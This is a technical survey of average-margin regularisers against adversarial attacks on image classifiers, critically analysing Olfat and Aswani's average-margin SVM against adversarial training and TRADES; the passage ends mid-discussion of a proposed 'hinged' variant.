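# Average-margin regularisers for adversarial robustness: how they are built and how they compare with other defences

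## Adversarial attacks, margins and the average-margin penalty

An average-margin regulariser is a term in a classifier's training objective that rewards a larger average distance between the training examples and the classifier's decision boundary. A classifier, usually a neural network, assigns a label to an input such as a photograph, and its decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label changes. A slight alteration is enough to change the label of an input close to the boundary, and anyone with access to the network can usually compute that alteration. Average-margin regularisers are one family of defences against such attacks. The dominant defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs that an attack has already altered. Both defences keep the boundary away from the data, but they differ mostly in how far away they keep it and for which examples.

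### Adversarial examples and budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it, and found one that was hard to see for every image and network they tried. Random noise was much less effective. A classifier still labelled about half of the MNIST handwritten digits correctly after they added noise of standard deviation 1, which left the digits hardly readable to people. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the effect with a picture of a panda that the network labels correctly and a copy that looks identical to the human eye but is labelled wrongly.

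The change δ from an original input x to an altered input x + δ counts as "small" if its length, measured by a chosen norm, is at most ε, the attacker's perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack within the budget.

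Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, give the customary budgets for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, as 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1; for the larger photographs of ImageNet, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. The fractions come from 8-bit colour, in which pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to eight steps. Budgets in different norms are not equivalent. A shift of 8/255 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the customary ℓ2 budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, knew of no published reason for the customary values.

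### How the standard attacks and defences work

Most attacks use the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the input, which shows how to change each pixel so that the loss on the true label grows. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave almost linearly, and derived from this a fast one-step attack. It moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the idea with smaller steps:

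x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

Here L is the loss, θ the network's parameters, y the true label and α the step size. If a step takes the point outside the permitted neighbourhood, the projection Π moves it back inside.

Adversarial training puts such an attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

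min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each batch of examples, PGD approximates the inner maximum by finding a damaging δ. An ordinary training step then lowers the loss on x + δ. The budget ε stays the same for every example throughout training. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around one image and found that it kept reaching nearly the same loss. They took this as evidence that PGD is about as strong as an attack that uses only gradients can be.

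TRADES is a variant that treats ordinary errors and fragile successes separately. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an exact decomposition. The robust error equals the natural error, which is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, plus the boundary error, which is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary. Their training loss has a part for each:

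L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′))

The left-hand term penalises incorrect labels. The right-hand term penalises differences between the outputs at x and at the attacked point x′, whatever the label, and PGD again supplies x′. A larger 1/λ increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7% and robust accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%. Like an average-margin penalty, TRADES pushes the boundary away from the data, but it only considers points within ε of x.

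Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, and a failed attack is weak evidence that a network is robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss it usually maximises. They proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an example as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, halving it when progress stalls and resuming from the best point so far. One of these maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's outputs. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. For 48 of 49 published models,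 AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten percentage points. Robust accuracies from before 2020 that rest on PGD alone may therefore be too high, and several of the average-margin methods date from those years.

### The margin, and two quantities that resemble it

The margin of an example is its distance in input space to the nearest point where the prediction changes, taken as negative if the classifier gets the example wrong. The minimum margin of a set of examples is the smallest of their margins, and the average margin is the mean. A hard-margin support vector machine, the classical linear classifier for separable data, maximises the minimum margin. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, Wu and Yu (2019) found that ordinary training can raise the minimum margin while lowering the average. Their average uses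 absolute values, so an example deep inside the wrong class increases it, whereas the signed mean correctly counts such an example against the classifier.

The average margin was used to measure robustness before it was used in regularisers. Szegedy and colleagues tabulated the average distortion that reduced each of their networks to zero accuracy. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defined robustness as the mean length of the smallest successful perturbation, and proposed comparing it with the average distance from a training point to the nearest training point of the opposite class. A classifier is fragile if its average margin is a tiny fraction of that distance, even if the margin looks large in isolation.

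For a linear classifier with two classes the distance has a closed form. Let the classifier return one label when w·x is positive and the other when it is negative. The boundary is the set where w·x = 0, and the shortest way there from x runs parallel to w. A step of length t in that direction changes w·x by t‖w‖, so the distance in the ℓ2 norm is

|w·x| / ‖w‖

For example, if w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), then w·x = 10 and ‖w‖ = 5, so x lies 10/5 = 2 units from the boundary. The nearest boundary point is (0.8, −0.6). Doubling w doubles both w·x and ‖w‖, so the distance stays the same.

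Deep networks have no such formula. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, is linear on each of a huge number of regions, one for each feasible pattern of active and inactive units. Finding the nearest boundary point exactly can mean searching through those patterns, and Wu and Yu note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in the worst case. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, still call an exact solution infeasible and approximate the nearest point with an attack. An attack that succeeds at some distance shows that the margin is at most that distance, though it may be smaller. Using this method on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they found that adversarial training moves the boundary further from the examples and flattens it, and that the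 distance depends more on the training method than on architecture or test accuracy.

The margin itself is too hard to compute, so many methods use a substitute, such as the feature-space margin. The last layer of a typical network is a linear classifier acting on the features Φ(x) produced by the earlier layers, so the closed form applies in feature space. Ignoring bias terms, the distance to the boundary between the true class y and a rival class k is (w_y − w_k)·Φ(x) / ‖w_y − w_k‖, where w_y and w_k are their weight vectors in the last layer. The feature-space margin m is the smallest such distance over all rivals. If a Lipschitz constant K bounds how far the features can move per unit change of the input, an attacker must change the input by at least m/K to reach the boundary. This makes m/K a lower bound on the true margin, but it is useful only if K is small. A network could increase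 m by scaling up all its features, but K would grow too.

The logit margin takes even less computation. The logits are the network's raw output scores, one per class, and the logit margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score. It is positive exactly when the prediction is correct, but its size does not measure distance to the decision boundary. Multiplying all the logits by 100 makes the margin a hundred times larger without changing any prediction or moving the boundary. To get a lower bound on the distance, we must divide the logit margin by a bound on how fast the difference between two scores can change with the input.

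Large logits can also make a model look more robust than it is. When the network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD can't use it to find an attack. This is a form of gradient masking. Croce and Hein found a clear case in a CIFAR-10 defence that had 79.67% robust accuracy under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, close to its clean accuracy of 81.30%, but only 40.22% under AutoAttack. In a PGD test of the same model, dividing the logits by a constant made the estimate much more accurate. A penalty on raw logit margins makes this failure more likely if nothing limits the scale of the logits.

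### The common template

With d(xᵢ, yᵢ) for the distance that a method assigns to training example i, almost every average-margin method fits one form:

minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · (1/n) Σ ψ(d(xᵢ, yᵢ))

The left-hand sum is the ordinary classification loss over n training examples. In the penalty, ψ is a decreasing function, so that larger distances cost less, and λ sets the exchange rate between fitting the labels and widening the margins. (The λ of TRADES works the other way round, since there a larger value weakens the regularisation.)

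The methods differ in which distance they use, how they estimate it, and how they weight or cap it. The distance may be the input-space margin or a substitute for it. The estimate may come from a formula, a local linear approximation, an attack or a proof. An attack overestimates the margin, while a certified radius, within which a proof guarantees that the prediction does not change, underestimates it. A local linear approximation can err in either direction, with no way to tell which from the training run.

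The weighting of examples matters because, with ψ(d) = −d, the penalty rewards every extra unit of distance equally, and the easiest gains may come from examples that were never in danger. Wu and Yu therefore give no reward to misclassified examples and none beyond a cap τ. From here on, the capped margin is min(max(m, 0), τ), where m is the signed margin. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) penalise each correctly classified example by max(0, d_max − d), which is equivalent to the capped reward up to a constant, and leave misclassified examples to the classification loss.

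Work on certified defences shows that an average with a loose cap or none can favour a trivial classifier over a more accurate one. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, studied classifiers that decide by majority vote over noisy copies of the input, a technique that yields a certified radius for each example. They proved that a trivial classifier that always returns the same label can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius if the certification draws enough noisy copies. In a small calculation with two equally common classes and 50 copies per input, the trivial classifier scored 0.565, while a classifier that labelled 90% of the noisy copies of every input correctly scored 0.544.

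The average margin has the same weakness. A constant classifier on two balanced classes has no boundary, so the half of the examples it gets right have unlimited margins, capped at τ, and the half it gets wrong count as zero. Its mean capped margin is τ/2. A classifier that gets every example right with margin r < τ has a mean of r, so the constant classifier scores higher whenever τ > 2r. In training, the classification loss discourages this extreme solution, but the average can still rise mainly through larger margins on easy examples. A cap helps only if it is not much larger than the margins a real classifier can reach.

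### Average margin as area under the robustness curve

An average distance and a robust accuracy seem to be different kinds of number. A short identity connects them.

Let R(ε) be the robust accuracy at budget ε under a perfect attack, that is, the share of examples whose margin exceeds ε. As ε grows from zero, R(ε) starts at the clean accuracy and can only fall. Now take a single example with margin m and slide the budget from 0 to τ. The example survives while ε is below m and fails afterwards. The stretch of budgets that it survives has length zero if m is negative, length m if m lies between 0 and τ, and length τ if m is larger. That length is the capped margin. In symbols, with 1[m > ε] equal to 1 when the example survives and 0 otherwise,

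min(max(m, 0), τ) = ∫₀^τ 1[m > ε] dε

Averaging both sides over the n examples, and exchanging the sum with the integral, turns the right-hand side into the integral of R:

(1/n) Σ min(max(mᵢ, 0), τ) = ∫₀^τ R(ε) dε

So the mean capped margin is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget, from zero to the cap. Take five examples with margins −1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and a cap of 2. The capped margins are 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 2, with a mean of 5.5/5 = 1.1. The area comes out the same:

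| Budget range | Margins of the surviving examples | Robust accuracy | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 2, 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 to 2 | 2, 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 1.1 |

The signed average of these margins without a cap is 1.3, and the example at distance 4 contributes most of it.

The identity holds for any set of examples, as long as the average and the area are computed on the same set. A regulariser enlarges the area on the training set, while a benchmark measures it on the test set. The identity also applies only to true margins. If an attack overestimates them, the measured curve lies too high, and the measured average exceeds the true average by the area between the measured and true curves.

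Other choices of ψ weight the area unevenly. Suppose ψ is smooth, falls to zero at large distances, and treats every misclassified example as if its distance were zero. Then the mean penalty equals ψ(0) minus the integral of w(ε)·R(ε) over all budgets, where w(ε) = −ψ′(ε) is the steepness of ψ at ε. A function such as e^(−d), which is steep near zero and flatter further out, puts most of the weight on small budgets. In the limiting case, ψ is a step equal to 1 up to some budget ε₀ and 0 beyond it, so all the weight is at ε₀ and the mean penalty is the robust error there. Adversarial training with a fixed budget minimises a smooth surrogate for this step, while average-margin methods spread the weight over a range of budgets.

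Benchmarks mostly report accuracy at one perturbation budget. RobustBench, the usual public ranking of robust models, uses AutoAttack at a single budget per norm. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 reported results for only one budget. A model trained to increase the area under the curve of accuracy against budget can do worse in such a comparison even if it achieves that objective.

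How much this matters depends on whether the robust-error curves of different models cross. Risse and colleagues construct a toy case with two classifiers that both separate the data perfectly. At budget ε, the first has a robust error of 0 and the second 0.5. At 2ε, the errors are 1 and 0.5. If the first classifier's examples all lie at distance 1.5ε, and the second's lie half at 0.5ε and half at 2.5ε, the average margins are identical. Neither the average margin nor the robust error at a single budget describes such a pair well.

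The robustness curves of real models also cross. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attack, Risse and colleagues compared an adversarially trained network with one trained on a loss that bounds the worst case. The adversarially trained network had the lower robust error at 1/255 (0.38 against 0.43), but the higher at 4/255 (0.68 against 0.57) and 8/255 (0.92 against 0.73). If these three points are joined with straight lines, the area under the robust-accuracy curve between 1/255 and 8/255 is about 2.2/255 for the adversarially trained network and 2.9/255 for the other (own calculation from the published errors). An average-margin criterion with a cap of 8/255 would therefore very probably rank the other network higher, while a benchmark at 1/255 would rank the adversarially trained one higher.

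Scionis and colleagues found the same instability in stronger models. Varying the ℓ2 budget moved 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the ranking, and varying the ℓ∞ budget moved all ten of their ImageNet models by at least two.

Evaluators have occasionally scored defences by average distance. The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge ranked defences by the mean ℓ2 length of the smallest perturbation that fooled them. An entry based on TRADES won by 11.41%, although TRADES trains at a fixed budget. Scionis and colleagues now propose to rank defences by the area under the curve, relative to the best result on each example from any model in their pool. By the identity, that area equals the average margin with negative values set to zero, provided no margin exceeds the cap.

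## Olfat and Aswani's linear term for support vector machines

The simplest average-margin penalty has no cap and rewards every extra unit of classification score equally. Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Average Margin Regularization for Classifiers*, proposed it for any classifier that labels an input x by the sign of a score h(x). With labels y of +1 and −1, the product y·h(x) is positive when the label is right. Training then solves

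minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢh(xᵢ)) − μ · (1/n) Σ yᵢh(xᵢ)

where ℓ is the ordinary loss and μ ≥ 0 weights the average. In the common template this is ψ(d) = −d, with a score in place of the distance d. For a linear classifier h(x) = β·x + b, the score equals the margin times ‖β‖. The term therefore rewards long weight vectors as well as large margins, and another part of the objective has to keep ‖β‖ small.

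Olfat and Aswani's linear term is meant to correct a weakness of support vector machines (SVMs) on small samples. Only the training points nearest to the boundary determine an SVM's solution, and a few such points can be unrepresentative. Olfat and Aswani draw two rectangular classes for which the maximum-margin line is badly tilted, although the points further away, which the average margin also uses, show the right orientation.

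Two earlier papers also used the average margin. Pelckmans, Suykens and De Moor, in *A Risk Minimization Principle for a Class of Parzen Estimators*, maximised it alone over weight vectors of length 1. The solution has a closed form, with the weight vector proportional to Σ yᵢxᵢ. On 13 benchmark data sets it was slightly less accurate than the competing methods, though not significantly so, and took much less computation. Zhang and Zhou (2013), in *Large Margin Distribution Machine*, added two terms to the SVM objective, one that rewards a large mean score and one that penalises its variance. Without the variance term, their objective is the same as Olfat and Aswani's after rescaling, apart from the intercept b. Zhang and Zhou wanted better accuracy on unaltered data, and Olfat and Aswani's contribution was to apply the linear term to adversarial robustness.

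### What the generalisation bound supports

Olfat and Aswani justify the term with a bound on the expected error rate L(h). With high probability, for every classifier h in the family and every threshold γ between 0 and c,

L(h) ≤ ζ·(1 − J/c) + (1 − ζ)·K + 4R/γ + terms that shrink as n grows

Here J is the average training score, c is an upper limit on |h(x)|, and K is the share of training examples that score γ or less. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random labels. ζ can be any number from 0 to 1 but must be fixed in advance.

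Olfat and Aswani interpret this as a trade-off between the minimum margin and the average margin. However, the right-hand side is linear in ζ, so for a given classifier and threshold it is lowest at ζ = 0 or ζ = 1. At ζ = 0 the average disappears, leaving a standard margin bound. The average helps only at ζ = 1, and at the same threshold this requires 1 − J/c < K.

Moving from ζ = 0 to ζ = 1 can lower the bound only slightly, by at most K·γ/c (own derivation). This is because a share K of the examples score at most γ and the rest at most c, so 1 − J/c is at least (1 − γ/c)·K. The paper explains the bound using the case where every training example scores above γ, but in that case K = 0 and nothing is gained.

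The average can still help through the choice of the threshold γ. At ζ = 1 the leading term does not depend on γ, so we can raise γ to c to minimise the complexity term 4R/γ. This may be useful for a complex family of classifiers, but the guarantee is still weak, because the average score must exceed 90% of the limit c to guarantee an error below 10%.

Pelckmans and colleagues had already derived a bound of this kind from Markov's inequality. The quantity c − y·h(x) is never negative, and it is at least c whenever the classifier errs, so the error rate is at most 1 − E[y·h(x)]/c. *On the Optimization of Margin Distribution* (2022) later gave a bound that combines the average margin with the semi-variance, which measures spread on one side of the mean. Including the semi-variance makes sense because the average margin is a weak guide to the error rate unless the scores are also concentrated.

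### The primal and dual problems

For a linear SVM, the loss is the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·h(x)), and the problem becomes

minimise λ‖β‖² + (1/n) Σ sᵢ − μ · (1/n) Σ yᵢ(β·xᵢ + b)

subject to yᵢ(β·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0

The slack sᵢ is the hinge loss of example i. The new term is linear, so the problem remains a convex quadratic programme and takes about as much computation to solve as an ordinary SVM. The hinge loss is zero for easy examples, those with a score above 1, whereas the combined loss keeps falling there at rate μ. Below a score of 1, it falls at rate 1 + μ.

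The dual problem shows the effect on each example. It assigns a weight cᵢ to every training point, with β = (1/2λ) Σ cᵢyᵢxᵢ, and solves

minimise (1/4λ) Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼyᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σ cᵢ

subject to Σ cᵢyᵢ = 0 and μ/n ≤ cᵢ ≤ (1 + μ)/n

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the inner product of two inputs, or a kernel function that replaces it to give a curved boundary. (The dual that Olfat and Aswani print has the same ratio of lower to upper limit, but it matches their primal problem only if λ in the primal is replaced by λ(1 + μ)/4.)

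An ordinary SVM has μ = 0, so points far from the boundary may receive zero weight. A positive μ gives every point a weight of at least μ/n. This minimum is 9% of the maximum weight at μ = 0.1, half at μ = 1, and 91% at μ = 10. A practical drawback is that a kernel classifier can no longer discard most of its training points, because each one contributes to every prediction.

As μ grows, the weights become nearly equal and the direction of β approaches that of Σ yᵢxᵢ, the solution of Pelckmans and colleagues. When the classes are the same size, this vector points from the mean of the negative class to the mean of the positive class. The penalty therefore moves an SVM gradually towards a classifier that compares class means. This classifier uses all the data, but distant points can dominate it because each point contributes to the sum in proportion to its distance from the origin.

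Unequal classes cause a more serious problem if the classifier has an intercept. Set β = 0 and move b steadily in favour of the larger class. The hinge loss on the smaller class grows at a rate of n_minor/n per unit of b, while the average-margin term lowers the objective at a rate of μ(n_major − n_minor)/n. The objective therefore falls without limit once

μ > n_minor / (n_major − n_minor)

At this point no set of weights satisfies the dual constraints either, and the best "solution" is to assign every input to the larger class with unlimited confidence. The threshold is 2 with a 60:40 split but only 0.125 with a 90:10 split (own derivation). Averaging the scores within each class before combining them would prevent the problem, because b would cancel. The paper's theoretical example avoids it by using balanced classes and no intercept.

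### The worked example

Olfat and Aswani construct a distribution in the plane to prove that the term can improve accuracy and robustness together. Half the inputs lie at (10, 0) or (−10, 0), a quarter at (1, 2) or (−1, −2), and a quarter at (1, −2) or (−1, 2). The label is the sign of the horizontal coordinate, so a vertical boundary through the origin classifies every input correctly.

Of the n = 4k training points, 2k lie at (±10, 0). The other 2k form k mirrored pairs, and a fair coin flip for each pair determines whether it lies at (1, 2) and (−1, −2) or at (1, −2) and (−1, 2). The proof relies on the sample in which all k pairs lie at (1, 2) and (−1, −2).

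On this sample the ordinary SVM finds the shortest β that gives every training point a score of at least 1. The constraints bind at the points at (1, 2) and their mirror images, so the solution is β = (1/5, 2/5), which has the direction (1, 2). The mean of yᵢxᵢ is the average of (10, 0) and (1, 2), which is (5.5, 1) and has the direction (11, 2). At μ = 4λ/15 the regularised SVM has exactly this direction, with β = (11/15, 2/15).

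Dividing the scores by ‖β‖ gives the signed distances to the two boundaries:

| Point and its mirror image | Share of inputs | Ordinary SVM, direction (1, 2) | Average-margin SVM, direction (11, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 1/2 | 4.47 | 9.84 |
| (1, 2) | 1/4 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| (1, −2) | 1/4 | −1.34 | 0.63 |

The ordinary SVM misclassifies the quarter of inputs that were missing from its training set. The average-margin SVM gets them right, but brings the boundary closer to (1, 2). Their robust errors follow directly:

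| ℓ2 budget | Ordinary SVM | Average-margin SVM | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.63 | 25% | 0% | Average-margin |
| 0.63 to 1.34 | 25% | 25% | Equal |
| 1.34 to 2.24 | 25% | 50% | Ordinary |
| 2.24 to 4.47 | 50% | 50% | Equal |
| 4.47 to 9.84 | 100% | 50% | Average-margin |
| Above 9.84 | 100% | 100% | Equal |

Which classifier has the larger average margin depends on the cap. With a cap of 1, the mean capped margin over the whole distribution is 0.91 for the average-margin SVM and 0.75 for the ordinary one. With a cap of 2.24, the average-margin SVM has the smaller mean, 1.61 against 1.68 (own calculation). Without a cap, it has a much larger average margin, mostly because it doubles the distance from the boundary of points that were already the safest.

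In this example, the penalty helps only in rare samples. The favourable sample has probability 2^−k. With 40 training points, k is 10 and the probability is 1 in 1,024, so the penalty lowers the expected clean error by only about 0.00024. By symmetry, it would help just as much if all the pairs fell at (1, −2) and (−1, 2), which doubles both figures. In every other sample, both kinds of pair occur, and the ordinary SVM already finds the vertical boundary, with no errors and a distance of at least 1 from every point (own calculation).

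The proof also lets μ depend on the data and sets it to zero in all unfavourable samples. That is legitimate for an existence proof, but a user who doesn't know the distribution has no comparable rule for choosing μ. On the favourable sample, neither classifier would make errors in cross-validation, so the results would give no reason to prefer the larger μ.

Adversarial training does not help on this distribution. For a linear SVM with an ℓ2 budget γ, it subtracts γ‖β‖ from every training score. When the data are separable with a margin larger than γ, this changes the length of the solution but not its direction, and the boundary is the same as the ordinary SVM's. Olfat and Aswani prove this for every training budget below √5 (about 2.24), the distance from the boundary to the nearest training points.

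### Must robustness cost accuracy?

The example was a response to Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, who argued in *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness* (2018, later retitled *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*) that adversarial training inevitably lowers clean accuracy. They proved this for one distribution, in which one feature equals the label y with probability 0.7 and −y otherwise. Another d features are normally distributed with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is small. Each of these is almost useless alone, but their average predicts the label with more than 99% accuracy if η is at least 3/√d.

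An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can shift each weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, its mean in the other class. The strong feature barely moves. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 7δ/3 against this attacker, which is 2.3% when clean accuracy is 99%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches 70% clean and robust accuracy. More data cannot remove the conflict between clean and robust accuracy, because the conflict is a property of the distribution.

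Olfat and Aswani answer that the trade-off is not general, which one counterexample is enough to show. Their example does not support their broader conclusion that adversarial fragility is a matter of overfitting. The ordinary SVM fails there because its sample is missing a quarter of the distribution, and the probability of this failure falls exponentially as the sample grows, whereas the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues holds even with unlimited data. The final version of the paper by Tsipras and colleagues also reports that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training data are scarce, so the two sides agree about small samples more than the dispute suggests.

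The linear term makes the classifier less robust on the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues. For large μ and unlimited data, the classifier's weights become proportional to the mean of y·x, which is 0.4 for the strong feature and η for each weak one. With η = 3/√d and large d, the weak features together far outweigh the strong one. Clean accuracy is about 99.9%, and robust accuracy at a budget of 2η is about 0.2% (own calculation). A large average ℓ2 margin gives no protection here against an attacker who can change every feature slightly.

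*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attacker's altered inputs are not proper adversarial examples, because the other label has become more probable under the data distribution. Its illustration uses a two-valued feature that matches the label 90% of the time and a normally distributed feature with η = 3, which predicts the label better. Moving the normally distributed feature from 3 to −3 reduces the original label's probability to below one in a million, even if the two-valued feature still supports that label (own calculation). The objection depends on defining a proper adversarial example by the true label probabilities. If the attacked input keeps its original label by definition, as in the usual robust-accuracy benchmarks, the theorem still holds.

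In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) give a different reply, based on real images. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes. The smallest distance was 0.737 on MNIST, where perturbations are customarily limited to 0.1, and 0.212 on CIFAR-10, where the limit is 0.031. If two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearer class is correct for every change smaller than r. A classifier can therefore be both accurate and robust on these data sets, and Yang and colleagues attribute the observed trade-off to training methods that generalise poorly.

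Training may not find such a classifier even when one exists. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a setting where an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a robust one exists, but learning the robust one takes an exponential amount of data. On data sets such as CIFAR-10, they found that the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance. This supports the part of Olfat and Aswani's view that insufficient data matters, but it gives little reason to expect that a linear penalty can make up for the shortage.

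Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) make the conditions more precise in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. They compare the best robust classifier with the most accurate one, allowing classifiers of any shape. Under regularity conditions on the data, the decision regions differ by a distance of at most order √ε, or order ε if the optimal boundary is smooth. They describe the result of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers, but that result's theorem covers any classifier. The two results are compatible because the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues has a feature with only two values, which violates the assumption of continuous densities, and because a small shift of the boundary can still change many labels where the data are dense.

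Some loss of clean accuracy can remain even with unlimited data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that in its model, apart from one special case, adversarial training with any positive budget loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, states that the trade-off exists for some distributions. The original theorem proves no more than this, and Olfat and Aswani's counterexample is consistent with it.

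### The experiments with linear classifiers

Olfat and Aswani tested the linear SVM on synthetic data and on MNIST. They drew each synthetic class near its own randomly oriented m-dimensional plane in a 200-dimensional space, with a little noise in all directions. They trained on nested subsets of 1,000 examples, tested on 10,000 under attacks of various sizes, and repeated this 100 times. The penalty improved both accuracy and robustness when the training set was small and the planes had few dimensions, as it was designed to do, but it did not have this advantage in every setting.

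On MNIST, the task was to separate handwritten zeros from ones. They trained each model on a random 10% of the available training images, set the parameters by five-fold cross-validation, and averaged the test results over 50 repetitions. The comparison included an SVM with an ℓ1 penalty on its weights, an adversarially trained SVM, and an older method by Song and colleagues that reduces the influence of outliers. The accuracies under ℓ2 attack were:

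| Method | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.2 | Budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM (ℓ2 penalty) | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.921 |
| SVM with ℓ1 penalty | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.714 |
| Average-margin SVM | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 |
| Adversarially trained SVM | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.979 |
| Song and colleagues | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.974 |

The ordinary SVM does surprisingly badly even when the images are almost unchanged. At a budget of 0.01, it misclassifies 6% of them, while every other linear method misclassifies less than 1%. Both the average-margin SVM and the adversarially trained SVM reduce to the ordinary SVM when their extra parameter is zero, so a well-tuned ordinary SVM should not be that far behind on such an easy task. The most likely cause is poor tuning of λ, though the paper doesn't explain the result. The gap of six percentage points at a budget of 1.0 is therefore weak evidence for the penalty.

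The comparison with adversarial training is more informative and much closer. At a budget of 1.0 the result is 0.983 against 0.979, or about eight images in a test set of 2,115 (own calculation). The paper gives no standard errors and doesn't specify whether cross-validation chose the adversarial budget for clean accuracy or for accuracy under attack. However, the worst ℓ2 attack on a linear classifier has an exact formula, so a weak attack need not distort the results. The experiment shows that the penalty can match adversarial training on an easy two-class problem with little data.

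### Why deep networks need more than this term

The 2018 version of the paper also contained experiments with deep networks. The final version, from March 2020, drops them and leaves deep networks to future work. In the earlier version, Olfat and Aswani trained a small convolutional network on 1% of MNIST, with all ten digits, and attacked it with up to 50 gradient-sign steps. The best average-margin network had an accuracy of 95.0% on clean images and 86.4% after 50 steps. The corresponding figures were 94.9% and 84.9% for the best adversarially trained network, and 94.8% and 84.4% for the best network with only an ℓ2 penalty.

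These results are weak evidence about robustness. The adversarially trained networks learned from images altered to fool a separate, ordinarily trained network. Mądry and colleagues' method instead computes new attacks against the current network throughout training, so the baseline was much weaker than the method it was meant to represent. The attack was probably weak as well. If the test used the step size of 0.02 that the paper gives for its training images, 20 steps could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet even the undefended network classified 92.8% of the images correctly after 20 steps, which suggests the attack was mostly failing.

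The objective is also unsound for deep networks. Multiplying the weights and bias of a network's last layer by a factor t multiplies every score by t. If the network classifies all its training examples correctly, the logistic loss falls towards zero as t grows, and the term −μJ falls towards minus infinity. The objective therefore has no minimum for any positive μ, and training can keep lowering it without moving the decision boundary. Larger scores also make gradient masking more likely.

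In a linear SVM the penalty λ‖β‖² prevents this, since it grows with t² and the average score only with t. The same penalty can fail in a deeper network. If all the weights are doubled in a network with four layers of ReLU units and no bias terms, the score grows 16-fold, but an ℓ2 penalty grows only fourfold and an ℓ1 penalty twofold, so for large enough weights the reward exceeds the penalty (own calculation). A small μ and a short training run may hide the problem. A remedy has to limit how fast the score can change with the input, and some later methods do this by using the same linear term in networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant.

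Olfat and Aswani suggest another remedy, a "hinged" average margin that ignores points whose score already exceeds a threshold γ. The term they propose to add to the objective is

−μ · (1/n) Σ max(0, γ − yᵢh(xᵢ))

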